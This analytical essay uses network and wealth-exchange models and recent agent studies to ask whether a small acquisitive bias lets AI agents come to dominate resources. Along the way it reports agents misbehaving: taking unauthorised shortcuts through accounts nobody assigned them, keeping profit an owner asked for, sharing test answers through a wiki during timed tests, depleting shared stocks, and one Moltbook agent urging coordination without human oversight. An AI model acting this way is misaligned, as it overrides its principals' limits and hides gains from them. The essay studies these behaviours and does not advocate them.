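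Random variation nearly hides an advantage this small. When each newcomer brings one link, Iyer's growth process implies that the favoured node has a 51.7% chance of leading its twin in the long run. If the advantage multiplies instead, the chance is 58% after millionfold growth and keeps rising towards 100%.

Ergün and Rodgers found the same contrast with a different method, by calculating the fraction of nodes that have k links. For large k, this fraction falls as a power of k. With additive fitness, the exponent is 2 plus the average fitness and is the same for every node. When they also included multiplicative fitness, each value of multiplicative fitness had its own exponent, and very large nodes were more common among the fitter ones.

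Group averages don't show this difference. In Ergün and Rodgers' additive model, a group receives incoming links in proportion to its fitness. If half of all nodes have a fitness of 1.05 and the other half 1, the favoured half receives 51.2% of incoming links. If the 5% instead applies only to the attraction from links a node has already gained, the long-run equation in Iyer's paper also gives 51.2%. Most nodes in a growing network are young and have few links, so they have had little time to benefit from compounding. Only the older nodes show whether the advantage is multiplicative or additive.

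### Can a constant ever decide which node is largest?

It can, but only if some nodes have an enormous one. Lodewijks and Ortgiese (2020), in *A Phase Transition for Preferential Attachment Models with Additive Fitness*, work with a node's additive fitness F_i, which is its entire drawing power before any newcomer links to it. When the network has n nodes, the i-th node to arrive has received on average about

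F_i ((n/i)^(1/θ) − 1)

links, where θ is 1 plus the average fitness divided by m. A node's own fitness multiplies a growth factor that depends on its age, and has no effect on that factor.

For a latecomer to become the largest node, its fitness must make up for the growth factor of the first nodes, which is roughly n^(1/θ) in a network of n nodes. If the average fitness equals m, then θ = 2, and a latecomer to a network of a million nodes would need a fitness roughly a thousand times the typical value.

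Lodewijks and Ortgiese prove that this leads to three regimes:

- When very high fitness is rare enough, one of the old nodes is the largest, and after some point the leader never changes.
- When fitness has a heavier tail but still a finite average, the largest node grows in step with the highest fitness in the network. The winner has to combine high fitness with an early arrival. For θ = 2, a power-law distribution of fitness is in this regime if its variance is infinite.
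- When even the average is infinite, the largest node's links grow in proportion to the whole network, while a typical node receives none at all.

Ergün and Rodgers had overlooked the second and third regimes. A slight acquisitive bias clearly belongs in the first, since the distribution of an additive advantage between 0 and 0.05 has essentially no tail. Under this rule, the oldest agents would stay ahead whether or not they were biased.

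A smaller constant can matter if gains rise faster than in proportion to holdings. Golosovsky (2018), in *Preferential attachment mechanism of complex network growth*, shows this with the equation

dK/dt = A(t) (K + η)^(1+δ)

where K is the number of links a node has received, η is its additive fitness, δ is positive and A(t) is a factor that fades as the node ages. Below a critical fitness, the node's growth levels off. Above it, growth runs away, much as it does for the fittest nodes in the multiplicative model. The additive model thus imitates the multiplicative one.

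Golosovsky cites measurements of citations to papers and patents in which δ is about 0.25. With that value, the equation implies that a node at half the critical fitness would end up with 37% more links if its fitness were 5% higher. For a node at 90% of the critical fitness, the same 5% increase would lead to about twelve times as many links. So even an additive bias could be important for agents whose gains accelerate with size. Experiments would need to test whether real agents' gains do so.

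Gains can also rise more slowly than holdings. The collaboration and film-actor networks that Golosovsky cites have exponents of 0.8 to 0.9, whereas exact proportionality would give 1. With exponents below 1, even an advantage that multiplies gains eventually stops widening the percentage lead. If one of two equally old nodes gains 5% faster than the other at any given size, its lead under the same kind of equation can reach at most 28% with an exponent of 0.8 and 63% with an exponent of 0.9. Whether a bias adds to holdings or multiplies them therefore depends on how gains scale with holdings as well as on the bias itself.

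Constants also affect how concentrated the whole network becomes. In Iyer's model, a node gains links at a rate of g (its reinforcement) times the links it has received, plus h (its initial popularity). Iyer proves that condensation occurs when the average of h/(g_max − g) over all nodes is less than 1, so a larger h can prevent condensation.

Suppose g has the fitness distribution from the earlier example, with density 3(1 − η)² between 0 and 1. If every node has the same initial popularity h, the average is 1.5h. When h is 0.5, a quarter of new links go to a vanishingly small group of the fittest nodes, and when h is 2/3 or more, none do. For agents, h corresponds roughly to the work an agent receives regardless of its size. An operator who guaranteed every agent more of this work would weaken the tendency towards a few large agents.

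### Why a rate of behaviour is not an edge

Experiments on acquisitive behaviour usually report how often it occurs, whereas an edge also depends on how much the agent takes each time. Suppose an agent takes a fraction x more than it needs in a fraction f of its decisions, and the right amount in the rest. Its average take is 1 + fx times the normal one, so

s = fx

An agent that takes 20% extra in 5% of its decisions has an edge of 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. Using the 5% as the edge would overstate it by a factor of five.

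Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues detected shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. They scored each run yes or no, mainly from the state of the computer afterwards, so their figures give f, how often an agent takes extra, but not x, how much extra it takes. If the agent had taken 20% extra in each of those 86 runs, its average edge across all the runs would be about 0.01.

That average would describe few of the ten models tested, because two Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases. The same conversion gives those two an edge of about 0.034 and the other eight about 0.004. Even these numbers are probably too high as estimates of unauthorised acquisition, because some of the shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance control, involve no resources, and the rules allowed the shortcut in two of the eight versions of each task.

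*SysAdmin* was designed in part to measure how much more an agent acquires than it needs, but the published results are again rates. Its automated judge flagged resource acquisition in 0.87% of tasks on average. For that rate to produce a 5% edge, an agent would have to take an extra 5.7 times the necessary amount in every flagged task. The runs also consisted of only ten tasks, with at most 25 turns each. *SysAdmin* leaves to future work the question of whether control over a system compounds over days or weeks.

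However, a low rate does not guarantee a small edge. An agent that takes nothing extra in 999 of 1,000 decisions, but takes an extra 50 times its normal amount in the other one, has an average edge of 0.05. That is five times the edge of an agent that takes 20% extra in 5% of its decisions, yet ten thousand yes-or-no scores could make the first agent look safer.

A benchmark that flags a whole task after one excessive request overstates the rate of such requests per decision, because a task may contain dozens of decisions about resources. If the operator refuses the request, the attempt reveals a bias but adds nothing to the agent's holdings.

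### A quota, a trading account and a budget that follows results

The simplest case is an agent on a fixed quota. Suppose it may use 100 hours of processor time each week, and unused hours lapse. An unbiased agent uses 80 hours for its tasks and a biased one uses 84. Both start the next week with 100 again, so nothing builds up. The quota also limits the effect of the bias, since no agent can use more than 25% above what the unbiased one uses. If unspent hours carried over and the biased agent saved its extra four each week, it would have 208 spare hours after a year. That growth would be additive, unless the agent could use those hours to obtain more. The agent could also bypass the quota, as in one of Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' tasks, where the shortcut is to submit a job under a more privileged account that nobody assigned to the agent.

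A trading agent that reinvests is close to the multiplying case, because the profit on a trade scales with the money behind it. HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* describes an evaluation that began in April 2026, in which ten AI agents traded with $100,000 each and the same tools and leverage. Because the agents started with equal capital, gaps between their holdings come from differences in percentage returns, which compound if they last.

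But an acquisitive bias need not raise those returns. An agent that takes larger positions than instructed enlarges its losses as well as its profits. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto* reports that four of six models ended a contest of just over two weeks with less than their initial $10,000, and ChatGPT lost 63%. The same trades with positions 5% larger throughout would have compounded to a loss of about 65%.

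Keeping profit is the more reliable route for a trading agent. Suppose an account earns 2% per month and its owner asks for half of the profit, so the account grows by 1% per month. If the agent quietly pays out only 45%, the account grows by 1.1%. After ten years, the account paying out half would be 3.3 times its original size and the one paying out 45% would be 3.7 times, though the owner might well notice the shortfall before then.

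If an agent's budget grows with its past results, an acquisitive bias could either multiply its holdings or add to them. Suppose an operator sets each new budget in proportion to the last round's results, and a biased agent always uses 5% more than its budget. If results rise in proportion to the resources used, the bias multiplies the agent's budget by an extra 1.05 each round, making it twice as large as an unbiased rival's after about 15 rounds.

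If results rise only with the square root of the resources, though, the lead settles at 5%. Each round preserves only half of the existing lead, in percentage terms, and the new overspending makes up the other half. If the operator judges results per dollar spent and the extra resources achieve nothing, the biased agent scores about 5% worse each time, so its budget falls behind. The same bias can thus give an agent a multiplying edge, an additive one or a handicap, depending on how its operator measures success.

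## Do AI agents that hold more, or take more, go on to gain more?

AI agents that hold or take more sometimes go on to gain more, but the evidence is thin. In the one experiment that gave money to randomly chosen agents, the money did not lead to further gains. On a social site for AI agents, a few accounts get most of the attention, but it is unclear whether the attention they received earlier led to the rest. Agents that grab a shared resource seem to end up with more than their neighbours, but often with less than they would have had by holding back.

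A bias can multiply an agent's holdings only if those holdings bring further gains.

### A town where money stays put

In *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026) let 100 agents run a simulated town modelled on Pokhara's lakeside district in Nepal. The agents work shifts, buy food and pay one another, and some own businesses, where they set prices and pay wages. A language model makes each agent's decisions. Regmi and colleagues tracked every rupee through 91 runs, most of which lasted two simulated weeks.

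In nine of the runs, after the first day, 20 randomly chosen agents each received 5,000 Nepalese rupees, about a fifth of the median agent's wealth. Because the choice was random, neither skill nor an acquisitive bias can explain how the recipients did afterwards.

After 311 simulated hours, the recipients still had 96.7% of their windfall. They spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, a difference that could be due to chance. Human households typically spend 20% to 50% of a windfall.

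If holding more money led agents to gain more, the recipients' lead should have widened, and it did not. But the experiment could only have detected fast compounding. Under preferential attachment with equal fitness, all holdings grow by the same percentage, so the grant should have grown at the same rate as agents' holdings overall. An average agent earned about 2,600 rupees in wages and spent about 1,900 during a two-week run, which would raise the median agent's holdings by about 3%.

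The same growth would have turned the grant into about 5,150 rupees. The recipients' final lead was about 4,860 rupees, with a standard error of about 280 (calculated from the published test statistic). This is compatible with growth of 3%, but growth of 20% is very unlikely.

The town also gave agents few ways to turn money into more money. The economic tools that Regmi and colleagues describe let agents buy food, start shifts, set prices and pay one another. An agent with spare cash had no obvious way to invest it, and its wages depended on the shifts it worked, not on its savings. In terms of the one-agent model, λ_1 was close to zero, so keeping almost everything, as these agents did, could add to their holdings without compounding them.

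Longer runs give a similar picture:

| Length of run | Number of runs | Correlation between first and last wealth ranking | Agents that moved to another fifth of the ranking | Share held by the richest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9 | 0.964 | 21% | 58% |
| 12 weeks | 4 | 0.832 | 45% | 54% |
| 26 weeks | 1 | 0.752 | 46% | 51% |

After two weeks the ranking looks frozen, which could easily pass for a rich-get-richer effect. After 26 weeks it has loosened, and the richest agents have a smaller share. In the 26-week run, the Gini coefficient eased from 0.674 to 0.643. (The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one holder has everything.)

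Exactly proportional gains would have left inequality roughly unchanged. A lasting multiplicative advantage would eventually have increased it, although inequality could fall for a while if the favoured agents started out poor. Income that does not depend on wealth reduces inequality. If every agent receives the same sum, the Gini coefficient is divided by the factor by which average wealth grows, so a payment worth 5% of average wealth would account for the whole drop.

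Equal payments can't be the full explanation, because they would leave the ranking unchanged and inequality stopped falling after about ten weeks. The 26-week figures come from a single run, so they could be unusual. The 12-week runs are better evidence, since all four had less stable rankings than any of the two-week runs.

Much of the money also stayed with the town's businesses. When Regmi and colleagues raised the number of arriving tourists twelvefold, business revenue rose to 4.6 times its earlier level, but wages rose by only 3%, which could be due to chance. The wealth figures cover only agents' wallets and bank accounts, so they would miss wealth that builds up in businesses. However, the extra revenue came from the extra tourists, so it is not evidence that a rich business attracts more customers than a poor one.

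The choice of language model also affected how firmly the rich stayed rich, even in the same town with the same rules. With gpt-oss-20b in place of Qwen3.8-27B, 62% more agents moved between fifths of the ranking, and the median agent ended up 23% poorer. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on either measure.

### Attention on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Agents there hold attention in the form of upvotes, followers and karma, a reputation score. For *Let There Be Claws*, Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026) collected 20,040 posts from the site's first twelve days. Upvotes were distributed far more unequally than posts, with a Gini coefficient of 0.992 compared with 0.601. The top 1% of accounts received 97% of all upvotes, so posting more can't explain most of the gap in upvotes.

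Agents that arrived early also received many more upvotes. The table compares their upvotes with what preferential attachment without fitness would give. The right-hand column is calculated from the square-root growth law, counting only the links that nodes gain after arriving, and is scaled to match the latest arrivals.

| When the agent first posted | Average upvotes on Moltbook | Expected from preferential attachment |
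|---|---|---|
| Earliest quarter of agents | 1,692 | 79 |
| Second quarter | 33 | 17 |
| Third quarter | 16 | 7 |
| Latest quarter | 1.9 | 1.9 |

Upvotes in the two middle quarters are within about a factor of two of the model's prediction. The earliest quarter has over twenty times as many upvotes as predicted, mostly because of a few enormous accounts. Its median agent had 21 upvotes, compared with 1 in the latest quarter. The comparison with the model is rough because it assumes that upvotes arrive in proportion to new agents.

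Price and colleagues call the pattern consistent with preferential attachment but decline to infer a cause. Early accounts had more time to collect upvotes, and they may also have had more skilled operators, promotion by the site, or less competition. Agents with better material may also have joined sooner.

Some of the early totals may be wrong as well. Price and colleagues recorded 886,840 upvotes for a single post. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.3 million posts from 40 days, including the same twelve days, but its highest count is 7,858. Either Moltbook removed votes in the meantime or the later collection missed the most popular posts. In the larger dataset, the top 1% of agents received 43.5% of upvotes, which is still very unequal but far below 97%.

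The larger dataset also has the best evidence that standing brings further attention. An author's karma was the best predictor of whether a post would get a response, ahead of follower count and post length. Posts by agents with over 1,000 karma got a response 96% of the time, compared with about 40% for all posts.

But karma seems to have had little to do with earlier success. Across agents, its correlation with activity was 0.05 and its correlation with followers was 0.001. The account with the most karma, about 235,000, had written only four posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that such accounts did not get their karma through normal voting. That would make it similar to the grant in the town economy, except that it was not given at random.

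A response on Moltbook may not be worth much. Half of all first comments arrived within a minute, and most had little to do with the post. The site gives its agents a checklist to follow every 30 minutes, which included commenting. The site probably also causes part of the feedback, since it ranks posts by score, so a few early upvotes can make a post easier to find.

Ting, Minetaki and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis*, found that agents' follower counts correlated more strongly with karma (0.43) than with number of posts (0.25) in a sample of 3,050 posts. They take this to mean that agents prefer to follow others with a good record. It could also mean that followers supply the upvotes that raise an agent's karma.

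A few accounts with huge karma and few followers may explain why the correlation of 0.43 differs from Zerhoudi and colleagues' figure of 0.001. Correlations of this kind are sensitive to extreme values, and a small sample could easily miss those accounts. Even if it is accurate, a correlation of 0.43 leaves over 80% of the variation in followers unexplained.

Comments were less concentrated than upvotes. Hou and Ji (2026), in *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, mapped about 161,000 links between agents that had replied to one another by 2 February. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of the incoming interactions. So it matters a lot whether one counts upvotes or comments when judging how strongly attention seems to compound on Moltbook.

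### Do the same agents stay on top?

The leading agents on Moltbook changed quickly, whereas under preferential attachment they should change slowly. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) built a separate network of who commented on whom for each day. They ranked agents by PageRank, which gives an agent more credit for attention from others who themselves receive attention. The top agents' combined share fell sharply after the first few days and stayed low. Each day had at most a handful of standouts, and they changed from day to day.

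This counts against strong compounding, but agents also left the site. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 93% of agents with at least five actions had become inactive at least two days before their 40-day period ended. An agent that stops posting can't collect comments on new posts, however many it received before, so Moltbook may be closer to the models with decay than to a network in which links last forever.

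Li and colleagues also tested whether agents learn from upvotes. They compared each agent's next ten posts with the best-rated and worst-rated of its previous ten. The new posts were no closer to the best-rated ones than they would have been if the ratings had been random. Agents therefore don't seem to have learned from their upvotes how to get more, which removes one way an early lead could have grown.

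Nobody knows how many of these accounts people steered. Price and colleagues cite a Reuters report of a security flaw, which also suggested that Moltbook had little or no way to check whether a human or an agent ran an account. Hou and Ji call the site a hybrid of humans and AI because people write the agents' prompts and goals.

Very fast posting suggests automation, but not necessarily a language model. The most active account still running near the end of Zerhoudi and colleagues' data collection had taken 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which looks more like a script than a language model choosing each action. An account that keeps gaining upvotes on Moltbook might be run by a capable agent, a busy owner or a short program.

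### Copying can look like compounding

A few winners can emerge even if nobody cares about past success. In May and June 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on timed questions, and thousands of the agents found a small public wiki they could edit from inside the test. They used it to share questions and answers with one another. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

The wiki had no index, so an agent could find pages only by guessing their names or looking at a list of recent edits. In *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) studied 1,201 usernames used to write on the pages about test questions. Agents chose a page roughly in proportion to its share of the last 100 edits, so a page with a fifth of those edits got about a fifth of the choices.

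That resembles preferential attachment, so De Marzo and colleagues separated the effect of a page's current visibility from that of its total audience. Among pages with similar audiences, a page with ten recent edits was about eight times as likely to be chosen as a page with one. When visibility was similar, having a few previous authors roughly doubled a page's chance of being chosen, but having fifty made no further difference.

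They then simulated agents that created a new page 26% of the time, as the real ones did, and otherwise picked a random line from the last 100 edits. The agents did not consider quality or popularity. Of the simulated pages, 2.8% attracted at least 20 usernames, compared with 3.1% on the wiki. For at least 40 usernames, the figures were 0.5% and 0.7%, a difference of one or two pages.

The concentration arises because writing on a page puts it back at the top of the list, where the next agent is more likely to see it. Unlike the advantage a link gives in the Bianconi-Barabási model, this advantage runs out after 100 edits unless someone writes on the page again.

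De Marzo and colleagues studied the popularity of pages, not the wealth of agents, but their result still weakens any argument that infers a difference in fitness from a very unequal distribution of upvotes. An agent could also stay visible by posting constantly, without accumulating anything, and would lose its place soon after it stopped.

### Does taking more pay?

On Moltbook, posts that openly sought power drew support. Those that PropensityLabs flagged as power-seeking had about 1.5 times as many upvotes and twice as many comments as the others in its sample. The accounts that posted them had about twice the karma and 1.6 times the followers.

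One agent, Senator_Tommy, wrote 23% of the flagged posts. It promoted a "Coalition" of agents that would coordinate without human oversight, and it proposed a shared pool of computing power. In Price and colleagues' data, it ranked second on the site by PageRank. It had received comments from 288 agents and commented on the posts of only 12.

These agents gained an audience, but an upvote takes no resources to give and provides no computing power. Calling for a pool of computing resources is also very different from taking any. A sample of popular posts can't show how often such appeals got little response. PropensityLabs also checked whether agents that saw such posts began to imitate them, and found no sign that they did.

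Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Human Values Matter*, studied a community that began with 25 agents. The agents worked in three factories and split each factory's output equally among its workers. They could give resources away or attack one another for them, and an agent that could not cover its daily needs dropped out.

When the agents' instructions stressed power as a value, agents betrayed each other more often and the population stayed smaller. The effect on the population was sharpest once about three quarters of the agents held the value. Output per agent rose, perhaps only because fewer agents shared the same factories.

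The same instructions were associated with somewhat more cooperation, so power was not purely destructive. Instructions that played down power also made the community more likely to collapse. But Zhang and colleagues measured whole communities, so their results don't show whether an agent that valued power ended up richer than a neighbour that did not.

### Greedy agents in a shared fishery

Games in which agents share a renewable stock, such as fish in a lake, test this more directly. In *The Subtle Art of Defection*, Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues (2025) had four agents play for up to twelve rounds and made one of them uncooperative, testing six kinds of bad behaviour, including greed, threats and panic buying.

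Four cooperative GPT-5-mini agents kept the stock going for all twelve rounds and collected 120 units each. With one uncooperative agent, the stock lasted six rounds on average and the average gain fell to 55.1 units. Greedy agents and those that rushed to take resources first caused the fastest collapses.

The average gain covers all four agents, but the uncooperative agent's own gain can be estimated from the published Gini coefficients. If the other three agents all gained the same amount, the fourth gained 1 + 4G times the average, where G is the Gini coefficient. Any other split with the same G would give the top agent less.

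| Model | Gain per agent when all cooperate | Average gain with one uncooperative agent | Estimated maximum gain of the uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 120 | 55 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 120 | 48 | 105 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 51 | 23 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58 | 33 | 75 |
| Mistral-7B | 20 | 20 | 35 |
| Mistral Large | 62 | 20 | 26 |

With GPT-5-mini, the uncooperative agent could have gained about 99 units while the other three gained about 40 each, but it would have gained more by cooperating. The same is true of four of the six models. The exceptions are Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral-7B, whose cooperative groups collected less than half as much as the GPT groups did, so a greedy agent gave up less by not cooperating.

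These estimates are rough because they combine averages over many games and all six kinds of behaviour. But they suggest that comparing agents within one group can be misleading. An observer who looked only at relative holdings would conclude that taking more had made agents better off.

The greed in these games was also much more than slight. In one of the plans that Kulshreshtha and colleagues generated, the greedy agent would take 25 units per round, while a cooperative agent took 10 on average. That is 150% extra, compared with 5% in the earlier examples. Under the plan, the greedy agent would collect 145 units before the stock ran out, more than it would have gained by cooperating, but greedy agents generally emptied the stock much sooner than planned.

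### Running down a reserve without greed

Smaller excesses can also destroy a shared resource. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Draining the Energy Commons*, gave four copies of one model a shared energy reserve for 24 rounds. They told each agent to keep its own electricity running, without telling it to be greedy or to protect the reserve. The agents could not communicate.

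Each night, each agent needed 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) more than its own supply could cover, or 11 kWh for the group. The reserve could hold 60 kWh and started half full, the level at which it renewed fastest. The main conditions differed only in how fast the reserve renewed.

All three models the study tested kept the reserve near or above its starting level when it could renew at least 11 kWh per round, but let it run down when it could renew only 10 or 9.17 kWh. In the scarcest condition, the reserve was practically empty at some point in 29 of 30 runs.

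The decline speeds up once it begins, because a smaller reserve renews less. In the scarcest condition, a reserve of 30 kWh renews 9.17 kWh per round, a reserve of 20 kWh about 8.1, and a reserve of 10 kWh about 5.1. Holdings do affect gains here, but they belong to the whole group, and the group gains less as it draws them down. Over 90% of the shortages came in the second half of the run, and they fell on the same agents that had drawn the reserve down.

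Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that the four agents could have preserved the reserve by all following a single policy, which could include switching off some of their demand. Longer reasoning helped Gemini-3.1-flash-lite considerably but did not help GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3.

None of this required an acquisitive bias. The rules did not let an agent request more than it still needed that night. In the first half of the scarcest runs, the GPT-5.4-mini groups requested about 9.5 kWh per night, less than the 11 kWh they needed and only 4% above the reserve's fastest rate of renewal. They still emptied the reserve in all ten runs.

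## Does it matter whether resources are limited or keep growing?

Whether resources are limited or keep growing greatly affects how much a small edge can achieve. In the network model, links never disappear and their number keeps rising, but money, computing time and customers change hands. Suppose biased agents have a 5% edge and start with 1% of all resources. If nobody ever loses anything, the unbiased agents' holdings must grow by a factor of about 10^40 before the biased agents hold half the total. If the total is fixed and resources keep changing hands, the biased agents can reach half in about 94 rounds of reallocation.

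### Gains and losses in one equation

Both figures come from the same equation. Let g be the rate at which an unbiased agent gains resources, per unit it already holds. Let c be the rate at which it loses them, through spending, expired leases or customers who leave. The holdings R of an agent with edge s then change as

dR/dt = [g(1 + s) − c]R

This is the earlier one-agent model for the case where all opportunities come from holdings, with losses added.

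If B is the biased group's total and U the unbiased group's, B grows at the rate g(1 + s) − c and U at the rate g − c. The difference is sg, so

B/U = (B_0/U_0) e^(sgt)

The loss rate cancels out, so for a given g the biased agents catch up equally fast with or without losses. Losses only change how much every agent's holdings grow in the meantime.

For the biased group's share to rise from 1% to half, B/U must rise 99-fold, so sgt must reach ln 99, or about 4.6. With s = 0.05, gt must reach about 92, which means that the unbiased agents gain an amount equal to their current holdings about 92 times over. If c is zero, as in the closed group described earlier, the unbiased agents' holdings grow by a factor of e^92, or about 10^40. If the total is constant, the same 92 rounds of gains only replace losses.

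### What one turnover does

A turnover is one round in which a quantity equal to all existing resources changes hands. In the simplest version, all agents return everything to a common pool, which then goes out again in proportion to each agent's fitness times its previous holdings. If the biased group had a share x, its new share is

(1 + s)x / (1 + sx)

and the unbiased group's is (1 − x)/(1 + sx). The odds, meaning the biased share divided by the unbiased share, are therefore multiplied by exactly 1 + s at each turnover. Going from 1% to half takes ln 99/ln 1.05, or about 94 turnovers. (If units change hands one at a time, the answer is about 93.) Another 94 turnovers take the group from half to 99%.

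| Edge | Turnovers from 1% to half, with a fixed total | Growth of unbiased holdings needed if nothing is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48 | 10^20 |
| 5% | 94 | 10^40 |
| 1% | 462 | 10^200 |

Halving the edge roughly doubles the number of turnovers needed when resources are fixed, but squares the required growth factor when they keep growing. With a fixed total, even a 1% edge could therefore matter within a realistic time if turnovers are fast. A pool of processors that changes hands every hour goes through 94 turnovers in four days, while customers who reconsider their supplier once a year would need almost a century.

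These figures are averages, and a group that starts very small may lose all its units by chance. Suppose units change hands one at a time. A unit moves from the unbiased group to the biased one with a probability proportional to U × (1 + s)B, and in the other direction with a probability proportional to B × U. The group sizes cancel, so the odds that a move favours the biased group are always 1 + s to 1. The standard formula for a gambler with a constant edge then gives a probability of 1 − (1 + s)^(−n) that a biased group starting with n units in a large pool eventually takes everything.

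A group with a 5% edge succeeds about 5% of the time if it starts with one unit, 62% of the time if it starts with 20, and 99% of the time if it starts with 100. If no agent has an edge, one agent still ends up with everything, and each agent's chance of being that agent equals its starting share.

Even when resources turn over, a lead widens only if the new allocation depends on the old one. The fixed weekly quota is the same regardless of past allocations, so the lead never widens.

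### When gains and losses nearly cancel

Most resources lie between the two cases. Suppose agents gain 5% of their holdings per month and lose 4.5%, so an unbiased agent's holdings grow by 0.5%. An agent with a 5% edge gains 5.25% and loses the same 4.5%, so its holdings grow by 0.75%, which is 50% faster. In general, an edge of s increases net growth by a proportion sg/(g − c), where g is the rate of gain and c is the rate of loss. This proportion gets very large as losses approach gains.

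The biased agent now doubles its holdings in about 92 months and the unbiased one in about 139. A biased group that starts with 1% of all holdings reaches half once unbiased holdings have grown about 9,800-fold, compared with 10^40-fold if the agents gained 5% per month and lost nothing. The time needed is exactly the same in both cases, about 150 years.

If losses rise to 5.1%, the unbiased agent shrinks by 0.1% per month while the biased one still grows by 0.15%. So when resources are scarce, a slight bias can determine whether an agent grows or shrinks.

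An acquisitive bias can also act on losses. If an agent gives up 5% less than it should, its loss rate falls from c to c(1 − s), and its lead over an unbiased agent grows at the rate sc. A bias toward keeping resources is therefore about as effective as a bias toward taking them when gains and losses are similar, and has no effect when nothing is lost.

The network model has its own version of this. Kong, Sarshar and Roychowdhury (2009), in *Experience versus Talent Shapes the Structure of the Web*, let random nodes disappear along with all their links. If c nodes disappear for each one that arrives, a surviving node's links grow as a power of time with the exponent

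η/A − c/(1 − c)

where A is a constant that plays the role of C in the original model. As in the equation for agents, fitness multiplies only the gains, and the losses are the same for everyone.

Kong and colleagues followed 17,500 web hosts for a year and estimated that at least 0.77 pages disappeared for every page created. If half of all pages were 5% fitter than the rest, their equations imply that a fitter page would have 14% more links than an equally old, less fit one once the network had doubled in size, compared with less than 2% more without deletion. However, only about one page in ten would survive that doubling, so few would last long enough to build a large lead.

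Deletion also makes hubs rarer when all pages are equally fit, and at the measured deletion rate, very large hubs would almost vanish. Kong and colleagues found that the real hubs persisted. In their model, this happens because fitness varies among pages, by far more than 5%.

### Fair trades can also leave one owner

When total resources are fixed, extreme concentration can arise even if no agent has an edge. The best-known example is the yard-sale model, in which agents trade in random pairs. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, describe each trade as a pricing mistake. A random fraction of the poorer agent's wealth passes from one agent to the other, and a fair coin decides the direction, so no agent gains or loses on average. Even so, one agent ends up with everything (the yard-sale theorem), and each agent's chance of being that one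 equals its starting share of the wealth.

Fair trades still hurt the poorer side because gains and losses compound. Suppose an agent with 100 units stakes 20% of its wealth in each trade with a much richer agent. If it wins and then loses, it goes from 100 to 120 to 96, and if it loses and then wins, it goes from 100 to 80 to 96. The richer agent risks the same amounts, but they are a tiny part of its wealth. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016) point out in *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange* that the wealthy can therefore lose more often without endangering their position.

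Börgers and Greengard prove the first half of the theorem by adding up the squares of all agents' shares. This sum is at most 1, which it reaches when one agent has everything. Each trade raises the sum on average by at least twice the square of the amount at stake, so the amount at stake must eventually shrink to zero. That can happen only if all but one of the agents run out of wealth.

The second half follows from fairness. An agent's expected share never changes, and its final share is either 100% or 0%, so an agent that starts with 1% must end up with everything 1% of the time.

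Finding one AI agent with nearly all the money would not show that it was biased, or even skilled. If five of 100 equally rich agents had an acquisitive bias that did not affect their trades, one of those five would still end up with all the money 5% of the time.

Börgers and Greengard note that the theorem still holds if some agents stake a smaller fraction of their wealth than others. A cautious agent has the same chance of owning everything as a bold one with the same starting share. An acquisitive bias that only made an agent trade for larger amounts would therefore leave that chance unchanged.

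### An advantage that belongs to the rich

The extended yard-sale model adds redistribution and a wealth-linked advantage. Redistribution takes a fraction χ of each agent's wealth per unit of time and divides the proceeds equally. The wealth-linked advantage biases the coin toss toward the richer of the two traders, in proportion to the difference in their wealth, with its strength set by ζ.

Redistribution alone, however slight, prevents one agent from owning everything, because every agent keeps receiving an equal part of the proceeds. With both forces present, the outcome depends on which is stronger. According to Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025), in *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution*, no agent in a large population keeps a sizeable share if χ is greater than ζ. If χ is smaller, the richest agent's share settles at

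1 − χ/ζ

If redistribution is half as strong as the advantage, one agent ends up with half of all wealth. If redistribution is 90% as strong, the richest agent ends up with 10%.

Boghosian and colleagues worked out how the richest agent's share, z, gets there:

dz/dt = z[ζ(1 − z) − χ]

This is again a rate of gain minus a rate of loss. The richest agent almost always wins its trades, so only the amount the others still have limits its gains. Its losses come from redistribution.

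The advantage ζ comes from being rich, whereas the edge s comes from an agent's type. An agent that loses its fortune therefore loses ζ but keeps s. Under ζ alone, two equally rich agents trade on equal terms even if only one of them is acquisitive.

The two can nevertheless lead to the same final shares. Suppose a fixed pool turns over in proportion to fitness times holdings, and that redistribution takes a fraction χ of everything at each turnover. If biased agents are a very small part of the population, their combined share settles near 1 − χ/s, which is the same formula with s in place of ζ. (This result follows from the turnover equation and does not come from a published study.)

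For example, if 1% of agents have a 5% edge, redistributing 1% per turnover leaves them with about 80% of all resources. Redistributing 5% leaves them with about 10%, and redistributing 10% leaves them with about 2%. The first two shares match those in the network model when newcomers bring 0.01 and 0.05 units, because newcomers and redistribution dilute a bias in much the same way.

The yard-sale results also assume that everyone can trade with everyone. When Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti let agents trade only with their neighbours on a random network, they found local condensation, in which rich agents dominate their own neighbourhoods but no agent dominates the whole network. An AI agent that deals with only a few regular partners might be limited in the same way.

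It is uncertain how well any of this describes real economies. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (Wagner, 2025), a master's thesis that compares such models with transactions in the cryptocurrency Ethereum, says they lack empirical validation. The yard-sale theorem still shows that concentration does not require bias, since one counterexample is enough.

### Which investors survive?

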